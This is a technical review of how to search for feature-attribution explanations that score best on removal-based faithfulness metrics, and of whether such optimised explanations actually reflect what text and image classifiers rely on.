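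The argument for the second metric is exact only when there are two classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing one word changes them to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while removing a different word instead changes them to 0.45, 0.55 and 0. Leave-one-out ranks the first word higher because removing it lowers the original class's probability more, but only removing the second word changes the predicted class.

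Removing the word that leave-one-out ranked highest changed the model's decision on 26.4% of two-class film-review sentences from the SST dataset. By the theorem, no explainer could have done better on this metric. Few people would call leave-one-out the best possible explainer, given how it treats redundant words, and Zhou and Shah suggest that the metric may be at fault.

They also point out that the relationship works in reverse. Any explainer d can be turned into a metric by measuring how close other explanations come to its own:

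m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

The explainer d gets a perfect score on this metric by construction, whether or not its attributions are faithful. That score is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the metric measures faithfulness.

### Two properties that make a search practical

For their own search, Zhou and Shah chose the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they call Δ. In the notation for ablated inputs used above, f(x) cancels out and leaves

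Δ = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(Kₗ) − f(Rₗ)]

Each term compares the prediction from the top l features alone with the prediction from all the others. Reversing a ranking changes the sign of Δ, so the average over all rankings is zero.

The search is manageable because Δ, like comprehensiveness and sufficiency, has two properties. It is value-agnostic, meaning that explanations that rank the features the same way get the same score, so an input with L features has at most L! different scores. It is also additive, meaning that the score is a sum with one term per step, and each term depends only on the features ranked so far. A search can therefore score the beginning of a ranking before choosing the rest.

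Insertion rank correlation is value-agnostic but not additive, because the rank of each prediction depends on all the other predictions in the series. For such metrics, Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a complete ranking and accepts fewer harmful ones as it proceeds. For metrics that also depend on the size of the scores, they suggest gradient descent where the metric allows it, but they did not test either method.

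### Finding the exact optimum

The words in a 19-word sentence, the average length in their data, can be ranked in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways, but there are only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subsets of those words on which to run the model.

This makes an exact search possible by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Let V(S) be the highest total fall that any order can accumulate while removing the words in S. Then V is 0 for the empty set, and otherwise

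V(S) = f(x) − f(x without S) + max over i in S of V(S without i)

Computing V from small sets to large ones takes 524,288 forward passes and about five million comparisons. Dividing V for the full set of words by L + 1 gives the best comprehensiveness, and recording the best choice of i at each step gives the ranking that achieves it. The same passes are enough for Δ, because they include every set of kept words as well as every set of removed ones.

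At this length, an exhaustive search through subsets is slow but possible. Zhou and Shah describe exhaustive search as impossible, which is true only of a search through rankings. Edin and colleagues ran about 50,000 passes a minute on longer texts, and at that speed the subset search would take about ten minutes per sentence. A 30-word sentence, however, would need more than a billion passes.

### Beam search, step by step

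The practical alternative is beam search. Zhou and Shah give this procedure:

1. Choose the beam width B, the metric and an input with L features. Start with one empty ranking.
2. Extend every partial ranking in the beam by one feature, trying each feature that it doesn't yet contain. In round l, the new feature gets the score L − l + 1, so the most important feature gets L and the least important gets 1.
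3. Add up the terms of the metric for each extended ranking, and keep the B rankings with the best partial sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings contain every feature, and choose the best one.
5. Subtract the same number from all its scores, choosing the number that makes their signs agree as well as possible with those of leave-one-out.

The last step handles words that count against the prediction, such as "cursory" in a mostly favourable review. It needs no extra forward passes if the metric involves removing words, because the first round already removes each word alone. It also doesn't change the ranking, so the metric stays the same.

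The result is still only a ranking. A gap of one between two scores could mean that the features matter almost equally or that one matters far more. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this limitation but note that popular metrics seldom use the size of the scores, and that many software packages show only the top few features. The ranking would not be enough for an auditor who needs to know how much a feature contributed.

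Each partial ranking has L possible extensions in the first round, L − 1 in the next, and so on, so the search examines at most B × L(L + 1)/2 extensions. The table gives the numbers for 19 words.

| Method | What it examines | Finds the best ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Every ranking | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ rankings | always |
| Dynamic programming | 524,288 subsets | always |
| Beam search, B = 100 | at most 19,000 extensions | not always |
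| Beam search, B = 10 | at most 1,900 extensions | not always |
| Beam search, B = 1 | 190 extensions | not always |

With B = 100, the actual number is 15,661, because the beam is not yet full in the early rounds. Each extension takes at most one forward pass for comprehensiveness and at most two for Δ. Some take none, because another partial ranking has already removed the same words.

### Why the width matters

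A narrow search can fail, as in the example where either a or b is enough to add 0.40 and c always adds 0.05. With B = 1, the search keeps c because it is the only word whose removal alone lowers the prediction. The search ends with the ranking c, a, b and a comprehensiveness of 0.1375.

With B = 2, the search keeps c and one of the redundant words, say a. In the next round, removing b after a lowers the prediction by 0.40, which puts the order a, b ahead. The search ends with the order a, b, c and a comprehensiveness of 0.2125, the best possible.

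A width of 2 is no longer enough if the text has another minor word, d, that also adds 0.05. Words c and d then fill both places in the first round, and the best partial rankings in the second round are (c, d) and (d, c). The search ends with a comprehensiveness of 0.15, while the ranking (a, b, c, d) would score 0.27. A search with a width of 3 would find that ranking.

Part of the difficulty is that the published procedure lets both c, d and d, c occupy the beam, even though they remove the same words and so have the same possible continuations. Keeping only the better order of each set would make room for another candidate. In this case, a width of 2 would then reach 0.21 with no extra forward passes, but the search would still miss the optimum. Dynamic programming finds the optimum only because it keeps every set.

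### Results on film reviews

Zhou and Shah ran the search on a publicly available RoBERTa sentiment classifier, with Δ as the target and B = 100.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Δ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
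| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search had the best score on all three metrics. Zhou and Shah take this as a sign that an explanation can be optimally comprehensive and optimally sufficient at once. The table doesn't establish that, because it compares beam search with only five other explainers, and the best possible scores may be better still. The two goals conflict for the words a, b and c, where the ranking with the best Δ is a, b, c, but its sufficiency of 0.1375 is worse than the 0.125 of a, c, b.

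The narrowest search (B = 1) achieved about two thirds of the total improvement over LIME, raising Δ from 0.649 to 0.697, compared with a final value of 0.720. Sufficiency was 0.020 at every width, so widening the beam improved only comprehensiveness. The gains beyond a width of 10 were small.

The search was also fast on these short sentences. On one RTX 3080 graphics card, with unoptimised code, it took 0.38 seconds per sentence with B = 1 and 4.37 seconds with B = 100, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. Raising B from 1 to 100 meant examining about 80 times as many extensions but took less than 12 times as long, probably because a graphics card can process many ablated sentences together and because many partial rankings share the same ablated sentences.

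Zhou and Shah conclude that someone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has no reason to avoid the search. The evidence supports their conclusion for this model and these sentences. However, LIME's running time depends on how many samples the user chooses, while the search's running time grows with the square of the text's length, so the search will compare less well on long texts.

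A tester can reduce the number of features in a long text by treating each sentence as one feature. The software that Zhou and Shah released does this for Yelp reviews, and also accepts image regions and table columns as features. A review of eight sentences has only 256 subsets, few enough for an exact search. However, the tester can no longer tell from the explanation which word in a sentence mattered.

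### Searching for a set instead of a ranking

Hase and colleagues searched for sets of tokens rather than rankings. For sufficiency, they looked for the set of at most 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens that best preserves the prediction. For comprehensiveness, they looked for the set of the same size whose removal lowers the prediction most. They then averaged the results over the four sizes.

Searching separately for the best set of words to remove at each size can produce a score that no ranking could reach. In the three-word example, the best single word to remove is c and the best pair is a and b. No ranking can put c first and still have a and b as its top two. The separately chosen sets would average 0.225 over the full series, compared with 0.2125 for the best ranking. Scores from this kind of search are therefore not directly comparable with those from beam search.

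Their most successful method was Parallel Local Search. For a budget of 1,000 forward passes, it works as follows:

1. Draw ten random sets of the required size and score each one. These are the starting points of ten separate runs.
2. In each run, swap a token in the current set for one outside it. Continue swapping at random until the result is a set that none of the runs has tested.
3. Run the model on the new set. Move to it if it scores better than the current set, and otherwise stay.
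4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each run has used 100 forward passes, and choose the best set from all ten.

Starting from several points reduces the risk of getting stuck at a set that no single swap improves. In the three-word example, a search for the best pair to remove can start from a and c and reach a and b by swapping c for b. Hase and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set early on, but found that accepting only improvements worked better.

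They compared Parallel Local Search with six other kinds of explanation and with random search, which draws sets at random and keeps the best. The table shows results in percentage points for BERT models trained on randomly ablated texts.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
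| SNLI | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 |
| FEVER | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Including models with ordinary training, it had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in all but one, where LIME was ahead on MultiRC. The largest improvements in comprehensiveness were on BoolQ with ordinary training, where Parallel Local Search beat LIME by 20.8 points and random search by 17.

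Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons, although LIME usually had better comprehensiveness. Two other searches were more elaborate, using gradients to decide which tokens to change, but their average scores were worse than random search's in 39 of 40 comparisons. This may be partly because gradient estimates can be inaccurate for large changes such as removing a token.

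### Was the budget equal?

Hase and colleagues gave each method the same number of model runs, typically 1,000 per explanation. But LIME used 996 runs to produce one set of scores for all four explanation sizes, and four more to test it. The search methods had a budget of 1,000 runs for each size, or 4,000 for all four. Whether this is fair depends on whether a user wants one size of explanation or several.

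In a further experiment, Hase and colleagues divided 1,000 passes among the four sizes, leaving 250 for each search. Search methods then did significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME did significantly better in eight. LIME was strongest on comprehensiveness for long documents. On FEVER with ordinary training, for instance, LIME scored 33.9 and Parallel Local Search scored 25.8, down from 37.7 with the full budget. Hase and colleagues suggest LIME for users who want comprehensiveness at many sizes on a limited budget, and Parallel Local Search otherwise.

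Methods that run the model the same number of times can still take different amounts of time. For 500 texts from Evidence Inference at one size, LIME took 2.5 hours and Parallel Local Search took five hours.

Hase and colleagues also compared the search with the exact optimum on the 500 shortest sentences in SST-2. With ordinary training, Parallel Local Search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.28, exhaustive search 56.29, and LIME 52.42. This is good evidence that LIME's rankings are not optimal, but weak evidence that Parallel Local Search is a good search method, since even random search scored 56.11. A text of ten tokens has only 252 subsets of five tokens, so a search that never repeats a set can test them all with 1,000 passes.

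Long texts are harder to search. On FEVER, the scores from Parallel Local Search were still rising after 1,000 passes, so the reported results there are probably well below the best possible. These texts average about 280 words, so beam search would examine more than 39,000 extensions per text even with a width of 1. Parallel Local Search can stop at any budget, although it then returns a single set instead of a ranking.

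Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, also searches for a set of features, but one that almost always preserves the prediction when the other features vary at random. It favors sets that apply to many inputs. The method combines beam search with a procedure for choosing which candidates to sample more.

In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, Anchors did worse than random search on both metrics for every dataset. However, they limited it to 1,000 passes and changed its replacement function, so the result is weak evidence of how well Anchors works as designed. An anchor must also work for many versions of the text, while the sufficiency metric tests only the version in which all the other tokens are hidden.

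### When leave-one-out beats the search

Madsen and colleagues tested beam search with B = 10 and comprehensiveness as the target, on RoBERTa models trained with masked fine-tuning to handle missing words. The table compares beam search with leave-one-out, where negative scores rank last. The values are the area between the random curve and the explainer's curve, in per cent, without the division that converts it to RACU. Higher values are better.

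| Dataset | Beam search | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| QNLI | 55.7 | 46.1 |
| MRPC | 45.6 | 37.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 41.1 | 40.2 |
| bAbI-1 | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| CoLA | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| BoolQ | 21.2 | 26.3 |

Beam search had a higher average than leave-one-out on nine of the 12 datasets where Madsen and colleagues could run it, and a lower one on bAbI-1, CoLA and BoolQ. The difference on bAbI-1 is well within the uncertainty across seeds, but the difference on BoolQ is substantial and also appeared with the larger RoBERTa model.

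Madsen and colleagues explain these cases by the limited width of the beam, since only an unlimited beam guarantees the best ranking. Another possible cause, which a wider beam would not correct, is that the search and the test used different measures. The search maximised the average fall in a probability as words were removed one by one, while the test measured classification performance after each further tenth of the words was removed. If removing a word lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.55 in a two-class task, comprehensiveness rises but accuracy doesn't change.

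Leave-one-out also had an advantage because Madsen and colleagues recomputed its scores after each tenth of the words but ran beam search only once per text.

The search was impractical on the four datasets with the longest texts: IMDB, bAbI-3, Anemia and Diabetes. It was hard to justify on bAbI-2, where one seed took almost 21 hours for 1,000 test texts, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out, and the area improved by less than one point. It was clearly worthwhile on SST-2, where sentences are short, because it took 18 minutes instead of nine and improved the area by almost five points.

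### Greedy selection of image regions

An image has too many pixels to rank one by one, so researchers divide it into regions first. *Less is More* (2024) scores a grid of patches with an existing explainer, then groups them in order of score into regions with equal numbers of patches. A greedy search builds the explanation by repeatedly adding the region that most improves a chosen objective.

Grouping 196 patches into 49 regions of four reduces a full greedy ranking from 19,306 evaluations to 1,225. But the search ranks each region as a whole, so if the initial explainer groups an important patch with three irrelevant ones, all four get the same rank. The result therefore still depends on the explainer that the search is meant to improve on.

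The 2024 method relies on submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. A function F of sets is submodular if adding an element i to a small set A helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set B that contains A:

F(A with i) − F(A) ≥ F(B with i) − F(B)

If F is also zero for the empty set and never falls when elements are added, a classical theorem guarantees that choosing k elements greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with k elements. The guarantee applies to the objective F, which may or may not measure faithfulness well.

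Whether a removal test has diminishing returns depends on how the model combines its features. With the redundant words a and b, keeping a adds 0.40 and then keeping b adds nothing, so returns diminish. But removing a has no effect, and then removing b lowers the prediction by 0.40, so returns increase. If the model needs both words, returns increase for keeping and diminish for removing. A model that combines some features one way and some the other is therefore not submodular for either keeping or removing.

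*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) accepts that interactions between image regions may break the condition, but argues that greedy selection still works well when returns diminish approximately. This is plausible for sufficiency, because evidence in images often overlaps, but less convincing for comprehensiveness, because the same overlap can make a greedy search start with an unimportant region, as it did with c.

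A successor, LiMA, which *Less is More* (2025) introduces, drops the condition. It still adds the region with the largest immediate gain, but it doesn't assume that the objective is submodular or that adding regions always helps. Choosing the first k of N regions takes

kN − k(k − 1)/2

evaluations, or 445 for the top 10 of 49. A full ranking takes N(N + 1)/2, the same as beam search with a width of 1. Without submodularity, the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

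### Why no search can guarantee the best explanation quickly

The smallest sufficient subset is hard to find even when the model is simple and fully known. Suppose each feature meets some of the requirements on a list, and the model outputs 1 if the remaining features together meet all of them and 0 otherwise. A small neural network can compute this function. The smallest sufficient subset is then the smallest group of features that together meet every requirement. Finding it is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

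It is much easier to find a subset from which no feature can be dropped. For this model, the tester removes each feature once and restores it if the output falls to 0, which takes L forward passes. But the resulting subset may be far larger than the smallest one. If one feature meets all ten requirements and ten others each meet a different one, a tester who starts by removing the feature that meets all ten ends up with the other ten, although that one feature would have been enough.

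Even this check takes many tests when removing a feature can raise the prediction. A subset of ten features may then contain a smaller sufficient subset even if no nine of its features are sufficient. To rule this out for an arbitrary model, the tester must test all 1,023 smaller subsets, including the empty one.

Finding the ranking with the best comprehensiveness is hard too. Suppose a model outputs the share of certain word pairs that still have both words. Removing either word breaks a pair, so the best ranking breaks the pairs as early as possible on average. Finding that ranking is the minimum sum vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard. Removing words has diminishing returns for this model, so submodularity can guarantee a reasonable approximation even though the exact answer is hard to find.

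A tester who knows nothing about the model except the outputs it returns must, in the worst case, run it on almost every subset of the words. Suppose the model has returned 0.9 on every input so far, and one partly ablated input remains untested. If its output is lower than 0.9, the best rankings all pass through that input, and if it is higher, they all avoid it. The tester therefore has to run the model on that input to be sure of choosing a best ranking. For an arbitrary model, the 524,288 passes that the dynamic programme needs for 19 words are close to the minimum.

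These are worst cases, and the search can be much easier on trained models. For an additive model, sorting the contributions is enough to find the best ranking. On the SST sentences, scores hardly improved beyond a width of 10, which suggests, but does not prove, that the search was close to the optimum. On news texts, Edin and colleagues needed a width of 1,000 before the best scores they found stopped changing.

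### What the search saves

Someone who has already chosen comprehensiveness as the target doesn't need to produce explanations with several explainers and compare their scores, because the search looks for the best score directly. They also don't need a separate removal series to test the result, because the search has already run the model on every ablated input in that series.

Whether beam search saves forward passes over LIME depends on the length of the text. LIME with 5,000 samples takes about 5,000 passes regardless of length. A beam search for comprehensiveness takes fewer than that for texts of up to 99 words with B = 1, and up to about 31 words with B = 10. For a 500-word text, B = 10 would take more than a million passes. The search also runs the model on ablated inputs, so it still has the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and it has to start again for each new text.

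Other explainers are still useful when the search has a limited width. A tester who already has a ranking from LIME can score it on the same metric with at most L more passes and keep whichever ranking scores better. The final score is then never lower than LIME's, which beam search alone can't guarantee.

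## Does the best-scoring explanation tell the truth about the model?

Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Zhou and Shah consider three ways this could happen when researchers search for the explanation with the best removal score. The explanation could fit the formula of one metric but do badly on closely related ones. Its high score could depend on the model's odd reactions to particular ablated inputs. Or it could do badly when researchers check it against features they know the model uses.

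### A definition or an indicator

Whether a high score can mislead depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose an advertiser wants to delete words from a message so that a spam filter's score falls as fast as possible. Comprehensiveness, with deletion as the replacement function, measures this directly. The best-scoring ranking is therefore the right one by definition, and the advertiser would have no reason to use LIME if it scored worse.

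An auditor usually wants to know what in the full text the model relied on for its prediction. Comprehensiveness is only indirect evidence of this, because every input in the removal series except the first has parts missing. A high score may reflect how the model responds to incomplete texts rather than how it reached its original prediction.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built models for which the two purposes lead to opposite conclusions. They wrapped the original model with a detector trained to tell whether a text was intact, contained only the top-ranked words, or contained only the remaining words. For intact texts, the wrapped model returned the original model's prediction. When the detector found that only the remaining words were present, the wrapped model set its confidence in the original class to zero.

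Wrapping the model this way raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews, with attention as the explainer, although the predictions and explanations for intact reviews stayed the same. Even random explanations of a wrapped model scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original model. The advertiser should accept the higher scores because the wrapped model's confidence does collapse when words are missing, but the auditor should ignore them because the model treats whole reviews exactly as before.

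Hsia and colleagues consider it legitimate to optimise a metric. They argue that a benchmark is useful only if serious efforts to improve its score also bring the improvement people want, as efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet did for computer vision. Their evidence suggests that comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't meet this requirement.

They also obtained high scores from EVAL-X, the separate evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. Their explanations listed the words in a review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. With ten such words, EVAL-X classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly, and with 100 words 92.4%, almost matching the original classifier's 92.5%. The scores correctly reflected that the words were informative about the reviews, but the explanations were produced without examining how the classifier used those words.

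Unlike these experiments, a search for the best explanation leaves the model unchanged, and an ordinary classifier has no built-in detector for damaged texts. The search could still find inputs on which the classifier happens to behave strangely, so Zhou and Shah ran several checks on its results.

### Scores on metrics the search did not target

Their beam search maximised the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and it scored higher on that target than all the other explainers they tested. They then scored the same explanations on four other metrics.

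| Explainer | Decision flip, most important token (higher is better) | Decision flip, fraction of tokens (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
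| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Gradients | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search came first only on the fraction of tokens that must be removed to change the decision. Leave-one-out came first on the most-important-token metric and on deletion rank correlation, as Zhou and Shah had proved it would. LIME also did slightly better than beam search on both of those metrics.

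These results are evidence against severe overfitting to one formula, since an explanation fitted only to the target metric should have scored much worse on the others. But the metrics are similar. The fraction-of-tokens metric uses the same series of ablated sentences as comprehensiveness, and all four metrics delete words in the same way. If the search exploited how the classifier reacts to deleted words, its explanations could still score well on these metrics.

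### Why random rankings win on insertion rank correlation

Random rankings had the best insertion rank correlation, which Zhou and Shah trace to a flaw in the metric. An explanation scores well if the prediction keeps rising as the tester adds words from least to most important. By convention, words that count against the prediction rank lowest, so the tester adds them first. The prediction then falls before it rises, which lowers the score.

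Suppose a classifier outputs 0.5 for an empty text, and the words "superb", "warm" and "dull" change the output by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The correct ranking is then "superb", "warm", "dull". Adding the words from the bottom of this ranking up gives predictions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The insertion rank correlation is 0.4, which is below the average of 0.53 for the six possible rankings. A wrong ranking that puts "dull" first, as the main reason for a positive prediction, followed by "superb" and "warm", scores 0.8.

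One earlier remedy was to leave out features with negative scores. Zhou and Shah point out that an explainer could then lower all its scores by the same amount until only the top word's score was non-negative. The correlation would be perfect as long as removing that word lowered the prediction. Ranking words by the absolute value of their scores hardly changed the results.

The flaw may affect some versions of the metric less than others. Monotonicity, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, still rated the real explanation better than the random one in about three quarters of the pairs that Chan and colleagues tested.

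### Adding noise to the ranking

The next check is whether a search's ranking relies on the model's odd reactions to particular inputs. Suppose deleting "the" from a sentence that has already lost some words makes the prediction collapse, but deleting it in other contexts has little effect. A search could exploit that one case by ranking "the" highly. LIME and SHAP are less prone to this because they combine a word's effects over many partial sentences.

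Zhou and Shah reasoned that such a ranking would be fragile, since moving a few words in it would change the partial sentences in the series. They replaced each explanation's scores with ranks, added noise from a normal distribution, and recomputed the metrics. With a standard deviation of 4, the highest level they report, words with adjacent ranks swap order 43% of the time, and words ten ranks apart do so about 4% of the time.

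Comprehensiveness and the fraction-of-tokens metric worsened slightly faster for beam search than for the other explainers, but beam search still had the best values on both at the highest noise level. Zhou and Shah conclude that the search overfits the model only slightly, if at all.

This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on a few accidental combinations of words. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a classifier may react oddly to deleted words in nearly every context. Hsia and colleagues' wrapped models are an extreme case of this.

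In a related check, Zhou and Shah correlated the explanations' scores with human ratings of how positive each word in the film reviews is. Beam search had the second-highest average correlation, after LIME. They acknowledge that this test assumes the classifier mostly relies on words that express sentiment. That assumption is plausible for an accurate sentiment classifier, but Jacovi and Goldberg exclude such human expectations from tests of faithfulness.

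### Planted clues

In their last check, Zhou and Shah changed the data so that they knew where the useful information was. They first gave each review a random label, which made its original words useless for predicting the label. They then added clues in one of three ways and trained new models on the result:

- A short insertion added one word at the beginning or end, such as "terrible" for one label and "excellent" for the other.
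- A long insertion added a sentence, such as "A total waste of time." or "I like this movie."
- A replacement changed common words and punctuation throughout the text. For example, all articles became "a" for one label and "the" for the other. On average, this affected 27% of the words.

Texts with either label received a clue in the two-sided version, but only texts with the second label did in the one-sided version.

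Zhou and Shah used the precision measure from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). If a text contains k clue words, precision is the fraction of the explanation's top k words that are clue words.

| Explainer | Short, two-sided | Long, two-sided | Long, one-sided | Replacement, two-sided | Replacement, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
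| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Gradients | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Beam search had its clearest advantage on one-sided long insertions. Deleting the inserted sentence turns the text into a typical example of the other class, so the search strongly favors ranking those words first. When the classes differ by a replacement, such as "a" for "the", deleting "the" leaves text with no article, which resembles neither class.

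Even the advantage on long insertions depends on the measure. A second measure is how far down the ranking one must go to find every clue word, as a share of the text's length. Gradients (0.30) and LIME (0.32) did better on it than beam search (0.38).

A faithful explanation can also have low precision, because researchers know which words carry the clue but not which of them the model uses. A network could recognise "A total waste of time." from "waste" alone. An explanation that ranked "waste" first and the other four words last would describe that network correctly but have a precision of 0.2. Replacements provide even more redundant clues, since any article or punctuation mark can reveal the label. The scores in the last two columns may therefore be low partly because the models use only some of the available clues.

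Zhou and Shah report that their findings largely dispel the concerns about optimising a metric. Apart from the planted clues, the evidence comes from one RoBERTa sentiment classifier, tested on sentences averaging 19 words, with deletion as the only replacement function. There, the searched explanations did about as well as LIME's on tests they were not designed for. That gives no reason to reject the search in favour of LIME, but it doesn't establish that either is faithful. The results also provide little evidence about long documents or images, where a search covers a much smaller share of the possible explanations.

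### Every explainer can have a metric that it wins

Zhou and Shah point out that any explainer can be turned into a metric on which it scores perfectly, and that every metric defines an explainer that searches for the explanation with the best score. They call this the duality of definition and evaluation.

They arrange familiar ideas on a scale by how researchers have used them. They place gradients at one end because, as far as they know, researchers have used gradients only to produce explanations. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are at the other end because researchers have used them mostly for evaluation. Leave-one-out is in between because it is both an explainer and the basis of two metrics.

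Zhou and Shah argue that these positions are largely a matter of habit. If someone proposed closeness to LIME's scores as a test of faithfulness, critics would reply that the test assumes LIME is best. The same objection applies to judging beam search by comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah propose studying the ideas themselves, such as how similar two of them are and whether some are inherently better, but they concede that no formal theory exists for this.

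*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the same researchers created both the explainer and the metric. The metric is the smallest change to a chosen set of features that makes the model misclassify an input. The explainer, GreedyAS, selects features to optimise that metric. Kiourti and colleagues argue that comparing GreedyAS with other explainers on this metric is biased.

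Some metrics are better than others despite duality, because we have independent reasons to trust them. For additive models, the ranking that scores best on comprehensiveness is also the correct one under most definitions of importance. We have no similar reason to trust a metric that rewards closeness to random scores. We also lose this reason to trust comprehensiveness when a model has strong interactions, as its conflict with sufficiency over redundant words showed.

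### When the explainer and the test both use masks

The same question applies to Madsen and colleagues' finding that masking-based explainers are the most faithful on models fine-tuned with masks. On SST-2, the area between the random curve and the explainer's curve was above 50% for beam search and leave-one-out, but only 31.8% for signed integrated gradients and −3.7% for signed input × gradient.

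Madsen and colleagues call this result expected, because these explainers use the model's ability to handle masks. Explanations computed from familiar inputs may be more faithful. But part of these explainers' advantage comes from the test's design, because the test and leave-one-out both mask words with the same token and measure the effect on the model's output.

Madsen and colleagues recompute the scores during the test, which increases the overlap between leave-one-out and the test itself. If they masked one word at a time, recomputed leave-one-out would always choose the word whose removal lowers the prediction most, exactly as a beam search for comprehensiveness with a width of 1 does. They instead mask a tenth of the words at each step, or about two words in a typical SST-2 sentence, so leave-one-out is close to a greedy search for a good result on the test.

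Not all of the advantage is built into the test. The test counts classification errors rather than changes in probability, and masking two words together can have a different effect from masking each alone. On bAbI-2, signed integrated gradients scored 40.3% and leave-one-out 40.2%, so sharing a mask token doesn't guarantee a better score. The available results don't show how much of the gap on SST-2 would remain in a test without masks.

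### Shortcuts that the explainer doesn't know about

A fairer comparison needs information that the explainer lacks. Zhou and Shah compare this to testing a classifier against correct labels that it doesn't have. Planted clues can serve the same purpose when testing explanations.

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in ordinary datasets without randomising the original labels. They added examples containing new tokens that determined the label, which made each dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut:

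- With a single token, the presence of one token or another gives the label.
- With a token in context, the token gives the label only if a second special token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, two tokens give the label through their order.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Performance on ordinary test texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points.

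The table gives precision on SST-2 for BERT and for an LSTM, a recurrent network. The gradient scores use the length of each word's gradient vector.

| Explainer | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Input × gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
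| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Plain gradients found BERT's shortcuts almost perfectly, although they are among the weakest explainers in Zhou and Shah's removal tests. For the LSTM, they typically found only one token of each pair. Input × gradient did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. An explainer that finds a single token can also fail on a slightly more complex shortcut, so one kind of planted shortcut is not enough to test an explainer.

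Small changes to an explainer also affected its score. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of each word's gradient instead of taking the vector's length, precision for BERT's single-token shortcut fell from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43. Results for "gradients" in two papers may therefore come from quite different explainers.

LIME did worse than gradients on BERT's more complex shortcuts, which suggests that removal-based explainers don't always do best on tests that don't use removal. But these BERT models had not been fine-tuned with masks, so the comparison doesn't refute Madsen and colleagues.

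Neither accuracy check rules out the possibility that a model uses only one token of a two-token shortcut. All the test texts with an ordered pair contain both tokens, so a model that used only the first would still get every label right. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding single special tokens to some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. If a model still used only one token, an explanation that named that token would be faithful despite a precision of 0.5.

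The findings may also not carry over to the model someone actually uses, because Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two classes, and each result comes from one trained model. A planted shortcut that is always right may be easier to find than the many weak clues in ordinary text. The method is most useful for a developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut and needs an explainer that would reveal it.

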